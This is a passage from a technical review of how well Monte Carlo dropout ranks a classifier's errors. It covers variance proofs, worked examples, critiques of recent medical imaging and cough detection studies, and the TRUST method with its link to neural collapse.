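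The limit disappears with a second hidden layer. Foong and colleagues proved that a large enough network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired. They also trained such a network directly to match a chosen variance curve, and it did. But ordinary training doesn't optimize for that curve, and they found that similar failures can persist in deeper networks. Djupskås and colleagues used two hidden layers, so the limit doesn't explain their flat intervals. Their network could in principle have had a higher variance in the gap, but training didn't produce it.

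The proof has limited relevance to image classifiers. Most have many more than one hidden layer, and Foong and colleagues think the problem matters most for data with few dimensions, where new inputs often fall between training inputs. Even in a shallow classifier, where the variance of a logit is also convex, the variance of a probability need not be.

### Spread that doesn't shrink with more data

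Epistemic uncertainty should fall as training data accumulate, but the spread of dropout's predictions need not. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that duplicating every training example leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The training loss is an average over the examples, so duplicating them all changes neither the loss nor the best weights, and the dropout rate is fixed in advance. A Bayesian who treated the copies as new observations would become more certain.

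Osband and colleagues call this result somewhat contrived. Real datasets grow by adding new examples, not copies. The proof also keeps the penalty on large weights constant, whereas the variational derivation in *Deep Insights* shrinks it as the dataset grows. With a shrinking penalty, duplication changes the weights, but the dropout rate still doesn't change with the data.

Verdoja and Kyrki derived their variance formula, which does not depend on the amount of data, by extending and correcting an earlier version of Osband's argument. They also tested small non-linear networks on 32,000 examples. In one test, the target values were noisy but had the same average for every input. When the last layer had a constant term, the network set its weights to zero and used the constant to output the average, so the dropout variance was zero despite the noise. When they removed the constant term, the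 variance was the same for every input and depended on the dropout rate.

In other tests, the data had no noise, but the spread still grew with the size of the predicted value. Verdoja and Kyrki show these results for networks without a constant term in the last layer, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary networks. The first test supports the more general conclusion that two networks can fit the same data equally well but have very different dropout variances, depending on how they represent the answer.

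Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a defect when dropout is supposed to measure uncertainty. With the rate fixed, a network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs for fitting the data. They therefore treat the rate as something to learn. *Deep Insights* shows for linear regression that the best rate falls to zero as the dataset grows without limit. With a single input, the average loss approaches

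$$\overline{y^2} - (1-r)\,\frac{\big(\overline{xy}\big)^2}{\overline{x^2}}$$

where $r$ is the dropout rate and the bars denote averages over the data. This is lowest at $r=0$. For a finite dataset, the loss also contains a term that pulls the rate towards 0.5, but its influence shrinks in proportion to the number of examples.

Gal and colleagues tested learned dropout rates on data scattered around a straight line, using networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the epistemic uncertainty fell, and the rates dropped from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. Those final rates are still high for 10,000 points of such simple data. Osband and colleagues point out that the method doesn't guarantee how fast its approximation improves.

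This argument matters less for ranking, because the order doesn't change if the spread is too large by the same factor for every image. But the ranking suffers if the spread is no larger for a rare tumour than for a common one. Learning the dropout rate doesn't directly correct this, because each layer has one rate for all inputs.

### Dropout before the last layer

Many networks apply dropout only just before the last layer. In that case, we can work out what the spread measures. For a classifier with two classes, let $v_j$ be the difference between the two classes' weights for feature $j$. Ignoring constant terms, the margin without dropout is

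$$m(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\phi_j(x)$$

The earlier formula for the variance of a single logit also applies to the margin, with $v_j$ in place of the class's own weights. Dropout multiplies each term by an independent random factor with variance $r/(1-r)$, so the variances add up to

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(m(x)\big) = \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_j \big(v_j\,\phi_j(x)\big)^2$$

For example, a classifier might have four features with weights of 1 and a dropout rate of 0.2, so $r/(1-r)$ is 0.25. One image's features all equal 2, and another's all equal 0.5. For two classes, the softmax turns the margin $m$ into a probability through the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$.

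| | Features all 2 | Features all 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 8 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the margin | 2 | 0.5 |
| Margin divided by its standard deviation | 4 | 4 |
| Probability without dropout | 0.9997 | 0.88 |
| Spread of the probability, linear approximation | 0.0007 | 0.05 |
| Spread of the probability, exact | 0.023 | 0.063 |

Relative to its size, the margin varies equally under dropout for both images. Their probabilities vary by different amounts because the slope of the sigmoid, $p(1-p)$, is almost zero at a margin of 8 and about 0.1 at a margin of 2. The linear approximation multiplies the margin's standard deviation by this slope, so the second image gets the larger spread and ranks lower. But the maximum softmax probability already ranked it lower after one pass.

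Going through all the possible masks gives the exact spreads. They keep the same order, but the second is only about 2.7 times the first, not almost 80 times. The linear approximation misses the rare masks that remove three or four features, and these masks cause most of the variation for the first image.

The example is special because all the features are equal and support the same class. In such cases, ranking by spread can give the same order as ranking by margin, but not at every margin. If the four features are all 0.05, the margin is only 0.2 and the probability is 0.55, but the spread is about 0.012. Ranking by dropout variance would place this prediction as more reliable than the one with a probability of 0.88.

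Dropout adds information when images have the same margin but reach it in different ways. Suppose three images each have a margin of 4, and the dropout rate is again 0.2:

- In the first, four features contribute 1 each, and the standard deviation of the margin is 1.
- In the second, one feature contributes all 4, and the standard deviation is 2.
- In the third, two features contribute 4 each and two contribute −2 each, and the standard deviation is about 3.2.

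The maximum softmax probability without dropout is the same for all three images. Dropout ranks the third image lowest because its features conflict, and ranks the second below the first because the second image's prediction depends on one feature. Whether such predictions are wrong more often has to be tested empirically, because it can't be derived from the formula. The formula also doesn't apply when masks in earlier layers change the features.

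A more general limit applies wherever the dropout masks are placed. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, point out that if a class has an average probability of $\mu$ over the passes, the variance of its probability is at most $\mu(1-\mu)$. A probability is never smaller than its square, so the average square is at most $\mu$, and subtracting $\mu^2$ gives the bound. The standard deviation therefore can't exceed about 0.1 when the average is 0.99, however much the logits vary, but it can reach 0.49 when the average is 0.6.

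Mutual information has a similar limit. It equals the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual dropout passes, which can't be negative, so it can't exceed the predictive entropy. In a two-class problem where the average probability of one class is 0.99, mutual information is at most 0.056 nats. Both disagreement scores are therefore low whenever the average prediction is confident, even if it is wrong.

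### Errors between overlapping classes

Mutual information can also miss errors when classes overlap, because it leaves out the uncertainty caused by ambiguous labels. Suppose two grades of a disease look alike in some images, and 55% of those images belong to the first grade. A network that has learned this proportion perfectly gives the first grade a probability of 0.55 on every pass for these images. Its mutual information is therefore 0, even though it will be wrong on 45% of them. These errors rank among the most trusted predictions, like image A in the earlier example of ten networks.

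Mutual information measures disagreement between a network's dropout passes and is designed to exclude ambiguity between classes. Better estimates of disagreement therefore won't help it detect errors caused by ambiguity, and they can even make the problem worse. As the network learns from more data, disagreement should fall, but the overlap between classes remains, so most of the remaining errors then come from ambiguity.

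Mutual information ranked predictions poorly in the thyroid study, which is consistent with this explanation. However, that study used separately trained networks instead of dropout and didn't test how much of the poor ranking came from ambiguous images.

Toure and Stephens cite work showing that, in practice, estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty often rank inputs similarly. One possible reason, based on the last-layer calculation, is that the sigmoid is steepest when the two classes are about equally likely, so the same variation in the margin changes the probability most on ambiguous images. Disagreement scores can therefore catch some errors on ambiguous images, but only by repeating information already in the average probability.

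### Noise from too few passes

With a limited number of passes, chance affects the order. Suppose the outputs follow a bell curve and one image's true dropout variance is 1.5 times another's. The estimated variances come out in the wrong order about 35% of the time with 5 passes, 28% with 10, 19% with 20 and 2% with 100. These figures come from the F-distribution. The real figures will differ because probabilities near 0 or 1 don't follow a bell curve.

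Systems with little computing power often use few passes. Solkhan and colleagues used 20 passes in their offline tests but only 5 to 10 on their wearable devices.

Scores that count votes also produce ties. If 95% of all possible masks would give the predicted class for an image, the chance that 5 random passes all agree is 77%. With 20 passes, it is 36%. Many images with different levels of agreement across all masks will therefore tie at the top of the ranking.

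More passes reduce this noise but don't fix the other problems in this section. If the predictions share an error under every mask, they will still agree after 1,000 passes. Checking whether the ranking improves with more passes can therefore distinguish a noisy score from one that measures the wrong thing. With dropout just before the last layer, the formula above gives the exact variance of the margin without any random passes.

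### When dropout should help

Dropout is most likely to improve the ranking when errors depend on a few units or on conflicting features, while correct predictions are supported by many units, because removing random units then changes the errors more. Dropout reveals little about which predictions are wrong when a misleading feature has spread across many units or the labels are ambiguous.

*Deep Insights* suggests that networks with more parameters than they need give better uncertainty estimates, because they can explain the training data in more ways. This assumes that the dropout rate rises with network size, since a wider network has a smaller spread at a fixed rate. *Deep Insights* also warns that a design chosen for accuracy may not be the best for uncertainty.

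When classes overlap, maximum mean probability and predictive entropy are safer choices than a pure disagreement score because they also reflect ambiguity between the classes. When the main concern is unfamiliar inputs, Djupskås and colleagues' results support combining several separately trained networks.

A simple way to check whether the spread adds anything to the one-pass baseline is to group predictions on labelled validation images by maximum softmax probability, for example from 0.80 to 0.85, and compare the error rates of the high-spread and low-spread predictions within each group. If the high-spread predictions are wrong more often, the spread contains information that the softmax score lacks, and a score that combines the two could improve the ranking. If the error rates are about the same, the spread mostly repeats the softmax score or adds noise.

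## How dropout rankings perform in tests

Tests of dropout rankings have given mixed results. Few showed a clear improvement over ranking by maximum softmax probability, and several compared dropout only with methods that also need many forward passes or several networks.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) ranked predictions on ImageNet by Monte Carlo dropout and by maximum softmax probability, and the simpler softmax score worked better. In later tests by Traub and colleagues, the two scores were almost tied on photographs of everyday objects.

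Dropout nevertheless remained popular. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 218 papers on uncertainty in medical imaging, in which Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method.

### Dropout against a single pass

The cleanest test compares one trained network's output with dropout on and off. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, did this with multilingual BERT, a transformer network for text in many languages. They trained it with a dropout rate of 0.3 to label text as simple or complex, using 6,215 examples in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. They tested it on held-out parts of the same collection and on encyclopedia and news texts, some in languages missing from the training data.

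The new texts were much harder to classify. Macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the two scores, fell from 0.83 on the original collection to 0.68 on the encyclopedia texts and 0.67 on the news.

The maximum softmax probability did well on nearly all of the study's measures, which covered ranking, calibration and abstention. The maximum mean probability from dropout was clearly better on only one, the macro F1 after rejecting the least confident 5% of predictions. The comparison chart standardises each measure across methods, so it shows which method did better but not by how much.

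Khallaf and Sharoff's own summary is more favourable to dropout. They conclude that softmax scores become less reliable on unfamiliar texts and on languages with little training data, while dropout stays strong across all languages. The averages over languages give this only limited support. They also found that rejecting the most uncertain 10% of predictions raised macro F1 from 0.81 to 0.85 on the original collection. This is a good argument for abstaining, but it doesn't show that abstaining requires dropout.

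In a test on health records, dropout did worse than a single pass. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, predicted lung and colorectal cancer from about 20 facts per person, such as age, diet and smoking. For lung cancer, AURC was 0.024 ± 0.023 with single-pass softmax entropy and 0.039 ± 0.034 with dropout, a small difference compared with the spread. For colorectal cancer, AURC was 0.045 ± 0.020 with softmax entropy and 0.222 ± 0.113 with dropout.

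The colorectal result is surprisingly bad, given that only 2.6% of the people in that dataset had the disease. On a test set with the same share, a program that called everyone healthy and ranked its predictions at random would miss every cancer but still have an AURC of about 0.026. The dropout classifier scored worse, so it either had an error rate far above 2.6% or ranked its errors worse than a random order would. Wang and colleagues list AURC without each method's error rate, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the ranking.

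### A reversed ranking in cough detection

Dropout ranking failed most strikingly on a cough detector. Solkhan and colleagues used a trained MobileNetV3, a small image network that receives each recording as a picture of its sound frequencies. They left its weights unchanged, ran 20 dropout passes on each of 12,161 test recordings and ranked the predictions by predictive entropy. They don't state the dropout rate.

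Entropy averaged 0.451 on errors and 0.571 on correct predictions, whereas a useful uncertainty score should be higher on errors. Accepting only the half of the recordings with the lowest entropy reduced accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%. By these figures, the accepted half contained about 91% of all the errors, and predictions in the rejected half were right about 96% of the time. Reversing the ranking would therefore have made it very good.

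On a cleaner collection of 2,000 environmental sounds, the same procedure lowered accuracy only from 97.2% to 95.3%. Coughs make up 2% of that collection, so accuracy depends mostly on recognising other sounds.

Most of the detector's errors on the larger dataset were false alarms. Solkhan and colleagues listened to 186 of them and found that 61% involved speech, such as people counting or saying letters. They attribute dropout's failure to the same errors occurring in every pass.

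Agreement between passes can't reverse a ranking by itself, though. If the passes hardly differ, predictive entropy ranks a two-class network's predictions almost exactly as the maximum softmax probability does. Solkhan and colleagues report that the passes agreed, with mutual information nearly zero for every type of outcome and the dropout average closely following the ordinary output. If the reversal is real, it therefore comes mainly from the network's own confidence, which dropout failed to correct.

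Another result in the same paper casts doubt on the reversal. After temperature scaling, accepting only the most confident half of the predictions raised accuracy by more than 11 points, to at least 89%. Temperature scaling can't change the order of a two-class network's confidence scores, so this half should contain nearly the same recordings as the half that scored 60.4%.

Solkhan and colleagues also changed the detector's probability threshold for reporting a cough, but this doesn't explain the difference. The original threshold was 0.70, and the new one, 0.54 after scaling, corresponds to about 0.80 before scaling. Only recordings with probabilities between 0.70 and 0.80 before scaling changed label. The network's average confidence before scaling was about 95%, so more than half of the recordings must have had a confidence above 0.80, and none of the relabelled ones can be in the more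 confident half.

The reported entropies don't fit the other figures either. For a two-class network with an average confidence of 95%, the average entropy can be at most about 0.21, but both reported averages are more than twice that. Unless dropout changed the outputs far more than the paper describes, at least one of these figures is wrong or comes from differently scaled probabilities. Someone should reproduce the reversal before anyone uses it as evidence about dropout in general.

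Solkhan and colleagues had more success with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a recording's features lie from those of correctly detected coughs, allowing for how the features vary together. Among the predicted coughs, a false alarm was farther away than a real cough 86% of the time. They don't report this percentage for dropout. The ranking was more reliable than any fixed cutoff. A distance threshold that gave an F1 of 82% on the validation recordings gave only 34% on the test recordings.

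### Average probability or disagreement

The choice of score can matter more than whether to use dropout. Toure and Stephens compared ten scores on retinal photographs from people with and without diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They trained an EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional image network, to sort the photographs into four grades, the top two of which require treatment. The network had a dropout rate of 0.3 before its last layer, and they ran each of the 7,948 test images through it 30 times.

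All ten scores came from the same passes, so differences in accuracy couldn't affect the comparison. But we can't tell from this test whether a single pass would have done as well.

Their main measure, the critical false-negative rate, counts only the most dangerous errors. It is the share of accepted images with a grade requiring treatment that the network labels as not requiring it. The area under the curve of this rate against coverage, where lower is better, was 0.249 for predictive entropy, 0.268 for maximum mean probability and 0.425 for mutual information. This area differs from AURC, which counts every kind of error and divides by all accepted images.

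At 80% coverage, the network missed 29% of the accepted critical cases when images were ranked by predictive entropy, 34% with maximum mean probability and 46% with mutual information. Accuracy on all accepted images varied much less, at 87.1%, 87.4% and 86.4% respectively. Ranking by mutual information left only slightly more errors in the accepted group, but many more of those errors were missed disease.

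Toure and Stephens repeated the test with two other ways of producing varied predictions: a variational network, which learns a bell-shaped distribution for its weights and draws new weights on each pass, and an ensemble of five networks. The table lists the area under the critical false-negative curve for each method. Toure and Stephens did not report the first two scores for the ensemble.

| Score | Dropout | Variational network | Five-network ensemble |
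|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.249 | 0.604 | not reported |
| Maximum mean probability | 0.268 | 0.639 | not reported |
| Mutual information | 0.425 | 0.436 | 0.354 |
| Cross-boundary score | 0.197 | 0.416 | 0.223 |

Mutual information beat entropy with the variational network but lost to it with dropout. Toure and Stephens attribute the changes in the measures' order to dropout's cruder approximation of the posterior. But the order reversed because entropy's score improved from 0.604 with the variational network to 0.249 with dropout, while mutual information scored almost the same with both. The two networks also make different predictions, so the table can't separate the effect of dropout from the effect of using a different classifier.

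The last row is a score that Toure and Stephens designed for this kind of problem. They begin by splitting mutual information into approximate contributions from each class:

$$C_k(x) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(p_k(x)\big)}{2\,\bar{p}_k(x)}$$

Dividing by the average probability offsets the limit that a low average puts on a rare class's variance. The cross-boundary score then looks for passes that move probability between a safe class $i$ and a critical class $j$:

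$$\mathrm{CBEC}(x) = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{safe}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{critical}} \sqrt{C_i(x)\,C_j(x)}\;\max\big(0, -\rho_{ij}(x)\big)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the two classes' probabilities over the passes. It is negative when one class's probability tends to rise as the other's falls. The score is high if some passes predict "healthy" and others predict "severe", but stays low if the passes differ only between two grades that both require treatment.

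Under dropout, the cross-boundary score had the smallest area in all 200 bootstrap samples. Disagreement between dropout passes can thus contain useful detail that is lost in mutual information, which treats all classes alike. But at 80% coverage, the network missed 32% of the accepted critical cases under the cross-boundary score, slightly more than under entropy. The score also requires someone to decide in advance which classes are critical, and it is well suited to a measure that counts exactly the errors it targets.

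Mutual information was also the weaker score in the glioma study. Gliomas are brain tumours whose treatment depends partly on their genetics. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues trained one network on MRI scans of 1,466 cases to outline the tumour and predict three properties: a mutation in the IDH gene, the loss of parts of chromosomes 1 and 19 (1p/19q co-deletion), and the tumour's grade. They tested it on 236 cases with a dropout rate of 0.25 and 30 passes. The ensemble in the last column had five members.

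| Property | Error rate with dropout | AURC, dropout entropy | AURC, dropout mutual information | AURC, ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1p/19q co-deletion | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Grade | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Predictive entropy from dropout ranked predictions clearly better than a random order, with an AURC well below the error rate. It removed roughly half of the avoidable area for IDH mutations and about 70% for grade. Mutual information matched it for IDH mutations but did worse on the other two properties. The average entropy of the single passes, which ignores disagreement between them, had the same AURC as predictive entropy on all three properties, so disagreement added almost nothing to the ranking.

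The thyroid study found that mutual information had the same weakness with separately trained networks, so the weakness isn't specific to dropout. The variational network was the exception, but the measure in that case counted only missed disease.

The good result for 1p/19q co-deletion is less impressive than it looks, because the network gave almost every tumour the same answer. Only 25 of the 230 tumours with known co-deletion status had the co-deletion, and the reported accuracies imply that the network recognised about three of them, so nearly all its errors were missed co-deletions. Finding its errors was therefore nearly the same task as finding the co-deleted tumours. The failure AUROC for predictive entropy was 0.84, close to the network's ordinary AUROC of 0.85 for telling the two kinds of tumour apart.

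Mosquera Rojas and colleagues chose the dropout rate partly from results on the same test cases, which may flatter dropout slightly.

### Deep ensembles

Researchers often use deep ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting weights, as the standard for judging dropout. Toure and Stephens cite Gustafsson and colleagues for the finding that ensembles give more reliable uncertainty estimates than dropout.

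The glioma results don't show such an advantage. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks with the same design, data and dropout rate as the original, then turned dropout off at test time. The ensemble and the dropout network had almost the same error rates and AURC. The failure AUROC for predictive entropy was 0.72 for the ensemble and 0.73 for dropout on IDH mutations. It was 0.84 for both on co-deletions, and 0.80 for the ensemble and 0.78 for dropout on grade.

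Running dropout in all five networks gave slightly lower error rates and an AURC of 0.09 for IDH mutations, but no method was best in every comparison. The test set is too small to determine which method is best. For dropout on IDH mutations, the 95% interval for AURC is 0.05 to 0.15.

Wang and colleagues found larger differences between dropout and the ensemble, but neither method was always better. On microscope images of blood cells, including some from a second source, the ensemble's AURC was 0.204, compared with 0.307 for dropout. The ensemble was also better for colorectal cancer (0.121 compared with 0.222) but worse for lung cancer (0.064 compared with 0.039). The spread of the ensemble's results was almost as large as their average for colorectal cancer and larger than their average for lung cancer.

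The two methods differed more consistently on unfamiliar images. Wang and colleagues measured how often an image from outside the training data was given a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. The first three rows come from a network trained on retinal scans, and the last three from one trained on blood cell images.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax entropy | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
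| Retinal scans from another source, same classes | 0.674 | 0.661 | 0.739 |
| Retinal scans of unseen classes | 0.386 | 0.392 | 0.497 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.900 |
| Blood cells from another source, overlapping classes | 0.657 | 0.657 | 0.847 |
| Bone marrow cells of unseen classes | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.943 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.670 | 0.683 | 0.798 |

Dropout never differed from ordinary softmax entropy by more than 0.018, as we would expect if thinned networks behave much like the network they came from. The ensemble beat both every time. On the unseen retinal classes, both softmax entropy and dropout did worse than chance, because the network's predictions were usually more confident for those scans than for familiar ones. Recognising unfamiliar images is a different task from ranking errors on familiar ones, so the ensemble's advantage here doesn't contradict the tie in the glioma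 study.

In the retinopathy test, mutual information worked better with an ensemble of five networks (area 0.354) than with dropout (0.425), but entropy with dropout did better than either (0.249). With dropout, switching from mutual information to entropy therefore helped more than replacing dropout with the ensemble. The five networks started from the same partly trained network and differed only in their later training, so they may have been less varied than a full ensemble.

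Ensembles take more compute to train than dropout, but not necessarily more to run. Wang and colleagues measured 0.0125 seconds per case for dropout, 0.0103 for their ensemble and 0.0013 for one-pass entropy. Dropout took more than nine times as long as one-pass entropy but did not outperform it on their health records.

### How easy voxels raise the AUROC

Dropout scores highest in segmentation, where a network labels every voxel (a 3D pixel). In *Confidence is Not Reliability*, Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) tested two networks on MRI scans of brain tumours in 126 patients. SegResNet was already trained, so they added dropout only at test time. They trained the other network, UNet-Res, with dropout. Both used a dropout rate of 0.2 and 20 passes.

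With predictive entropy, the failure AUROC for individual voxels was 0.977 for SegResNet and 0.975 for UNet-Res. With mutual information, it was 0.981 for SegResNet and 0.969 for UNet-Res. Wong and colleagues did not compare these scores with those from a single pass.

Values this high can come mainly from easy background. In their data, 98.5% of voxels had an average tumour probability below 0.05. Suppose a scan has a million voxels, and the network gets 985,000 background voxels right with almost no uncertainty. The other 15,000 are hard, and it gets 3,000 of them wrong. Suppose also that the uncertainty score is random within those 15,000.

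Let $s$ be the share of correct voxels that are easy, and $A$ the failure AUROC within the hard region. Since every error is more uncertain than every easy voxel, the AUROC for the whole scan is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_f = s + (1-s)A$$

In the example, $s$ is 985,000 out of 997,000, or 0.988, and $A$ is 0.5. The AUROC is 0.994, even though a radiologist can't use the score to tell which of the hard voxels are wrong. Wong and colleagues warn that this imbalance may inflate their values.

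The enhancing tumour is the part that lights up with a contrast agent, and it helps doctors judge whether treatment is working. In this region, UNet-Res had an average entropy of 0.054, compared with 0.336 for SegResNet. It was also less accurate, with a Dice score of 0.714 compared with 0.918. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, and a perfect match scores 1. UNet-Res's entropy was as low for patients whose enhancing tumour it outlined badly as for those whose tumour it outlined well.

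Wong and colleagues' results suggest that the ranking failed as well as the calibration, though their paper describes a good ranking that hid poor calibration. Among voxels to which UNet-Res gave an enhancing-tumour probability between 0.1 and 0.9, about 40% were truly tumour, whatever the probability. A voxel at 0.9 was therefore no more likely to be tumour than one at 0.2, and recalibration by an increasing function couldn't fix that.

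They also report a calibration error of 0.915 for UNet-Res in this region and 0.170 for SegResNet. The first value seems too high for a network with a Dice score of 0.714, and it may partly reflect how they selected voxels. They included voxels with a probability of 0.1 or less only if these were truly tumour, so each group of such voxels has an error of at least 0.9.

An average over voxels can be more useful than individual voxel scores for deciding which patients' scans to review. Wong and colleagues sorted patients by SegResNet's average entropy and found that the median Dice score for the whole tumour was 0.925 in the most certain quarter and 0.835 in the least certain.

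Mosquera Rojas and colleagues found that Dice score had almost no correlation with entropy averaged over the whole brain, but correlated strongly with entropy averaged within the predicted tumour. With the tumour average, a randomly chosen case with a Dice score of 0.7 or less had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen better case 95% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.95. This AUROC compares whole cases, so easy background voxels can't inflate it as they can inflate an AUROC computed over voxels.

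### Where dropout helped and where it didn't

The table covers the main tests of error ranking from 2026. "Same weights" means that both scores came from one trained network.

| Test | Dropout score | Compared with | Same weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple or complex text (Khallaf and Sharoff) | maximum mean probability | maximum softmax probability, one pass | yes | about equal; dropout clearly ahead on one measure |
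| Coughs (Solkhan and colleagues) | predictive entropy | temperature-scaled confidence | yes | order reversed, but the two results conflict |
| Lung cancer (Wang and colleagues) | dropout uncertainty | softmax entropy | unclear | slightly worse, within the spread |
| Colorectal cancer (Wang and colleagues) | dropout uncertainty | softmax entropy | unclear | much worse; error rates missing |
| Retinopathy (Toure and Stephens) | mutual information | maximum mean probability | yes | worse, mostly through missed disease |
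| Retinopathy (Toure and Stephens) | cross-boundary score | predictive entropy, same passes | yes | better over all coverages, slightly worse at 80% |
| Glioma properties (Mosquera Rojas and colleagues) | predictive entropy | ensemble of five networks | no | about equal |
| Glioma properties (Mosquera Rojas and colleagues) | mutual information | predictive entropy, same passes | yes | equal on one property, worse on two |
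| Tumour outlines, SegResNet (Wong and colleagues) | average entropy per patient | no other score | – | helped to find poorer outlines |
| Enhancing tumour, UNet-Res (Wong and colleagues) | average entropy per patient | no other score | – | did not separate good outlines from bad ones |

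## TRUST: correcting for noisy weights at test time

Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, attribute the weak rankings from dropout to noise in the trained weights, meaning small deviations that leave most predicted classes correct but disturb the finer differences between scores. They suggest that training may stop before the loss has fully converged, and that a network with more weights than it needs may keep noisy ones that become active only on new images. They argue that this noise affects any score computed from the network's outputs, including the maximum softmax probability and the dropout scores.

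TRUST (Test-time Resource Utilization for Superior Trustworthiness) spends extra computation on each test image. It alters the image until the network assigns its prediction a probability close to 1, then measures how much the direction of the image's feature vector has changed. The method could rank predictions well even if the noisy-weights explanation is wrong, so the ranking and the explanation need separate tests.

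### How noise could scramble the order

Suppose noise-free weights would give image $i$ the score $s_i$, and the real network gives $s_i$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noise is independent between images, the difference between two scores has noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The probability that two images with $s_i > s_j$ come out in the wrong order is then

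$$P_{ij} = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

For example, suppose two images in a two-class problem have margins of 6.5 and 6, and the noise in each margin has a standard deviation of 0.5. A predicted class changes only if its margin falls below zero, which practically never happens because zero is at least 12 standard deviations away. But the chance that the two images swap places in the ranking is $1-\Phi(0.71)$, or 24%. Noise can therefore change the ranking without changing the accuracy.

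A similar effect occurs in language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) examines models with some attention layers removed and points out that small shifts in the logits can harm calibration without changing a prediction. The parallel is only partial because calibration can get worse while the ranking of predictions stays the same.

Swapping two correct predictions leaves AURC unchanged, so not every swap matters for reliability. The noise-free score $s_i$ can also be a poor indicator of the probability of error. For example, the skin classifier that relied on rulers would make confident errors even without noise.

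The formula also assumes independent noise, but every image passes through the same weights. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) shows that random weight noise adds variance but no bias to scores that are linear in the weights. The logits are linear in the last layer's weights, so we can work out how the noise affects two images together. If each of these weights has independent noise with standard deviation $\eta$, and two images have the same two leading classes, the noise in the difference between their margins has variance

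$$2\eta^2\,\lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector. Images with similar features get similar noise, most of which cancels. If the two feature vectors in the example have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the chance of a swap falls from 24% to about 1%. The independent formula is about right only when the features are nearly perpendicular.

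Deep ensembles provide some indirect evidence about whether weight noise is a major cause of bad rankings. If the noise in a score differs independently between training runs, averaging five networks divides its standard deviation by $\sqrt{5}$, which would cut the 24% to about 6%. Dropout can't remove this noise by averaging, because all its passes use the same trained weights. If weight noise were a major cause, ensembles should usually rank predictions clearly better than dropout does. The ensemble did so for blood cells, but in the glioma study the two methods were about equal. Ensembles also change the predictions, so neither result settles whether weight noise is a major cause.

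### Clusters in feature space

Harikumar and Rana picture the features of the training images as small, widely separated clusters of points on a high-dimensional sphere. They call the centre of each cluster a mode, and argue that the angle between a test image's features and the nearest mode should therefore reflect epistemic uncertainty.

This picture generalises a phenomenon called neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image network on seven datasets and continued after the networks had classified practically every training image correctly. They observed four changes:

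1. The features of all training images in a class shrank towards a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two approached $-1/(C-1)$, which is about −0.11 for ten classes.
3. The last layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's mean.
4. The network's decisions approached a simple rule, which assigns an image to the class with the nearest mean.

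Harikumar and Rana allow each class to have several modes instead of one. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) provides the best support for this. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five merged labels. The features collapsed into five clusters, but each contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. A clustering program recovered the original classes without using their labels, well enough to train a linear classifier with 93% accuracy on all ten. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

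However, Yang and colleagues found these smaller clusters in the little variation that remained after the collapse. Two modes of the same class were therefore much closer together than different classes were, whereas TRUST assumes that all the clusters are well separated.

Neural collapse describes training images, while TRUST scores new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse doesn't carry over to test images for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, though Yang and colleagues cite another study that found it does. TRUST can rank test images only if their collapse is incomplete, because if every image landed exactly on a mode, all their angles would be zero.

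To argue that the clusters are far apart, Harikumar and Rana use a theorem about random points. For $n$ points spread uniformly over a unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, they put the expected smallest cosine between any two points at about $-\sqrt{2\ln n/d}$. The constant appears to be wrong. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and the cosine for a single pair has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the smallest cosine should be about

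$$-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(n^2/2)}{d}} \approx -\sqrt{\frac{4\ln n}{d}}$$

Their proof counts the pairs correctly but drops the square on $n$ when taking the logarithm. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved a more exact result whose leading term has the constant 4. For 50,000 points in 512 dimensions, this gives a smallest cosine of about −0.29, while Harikumar and Rana's formula gives −0.21. Their conclusion still holds because both values approach zero as the number of dimensions grows, and any two random points become nearly perpendicular.

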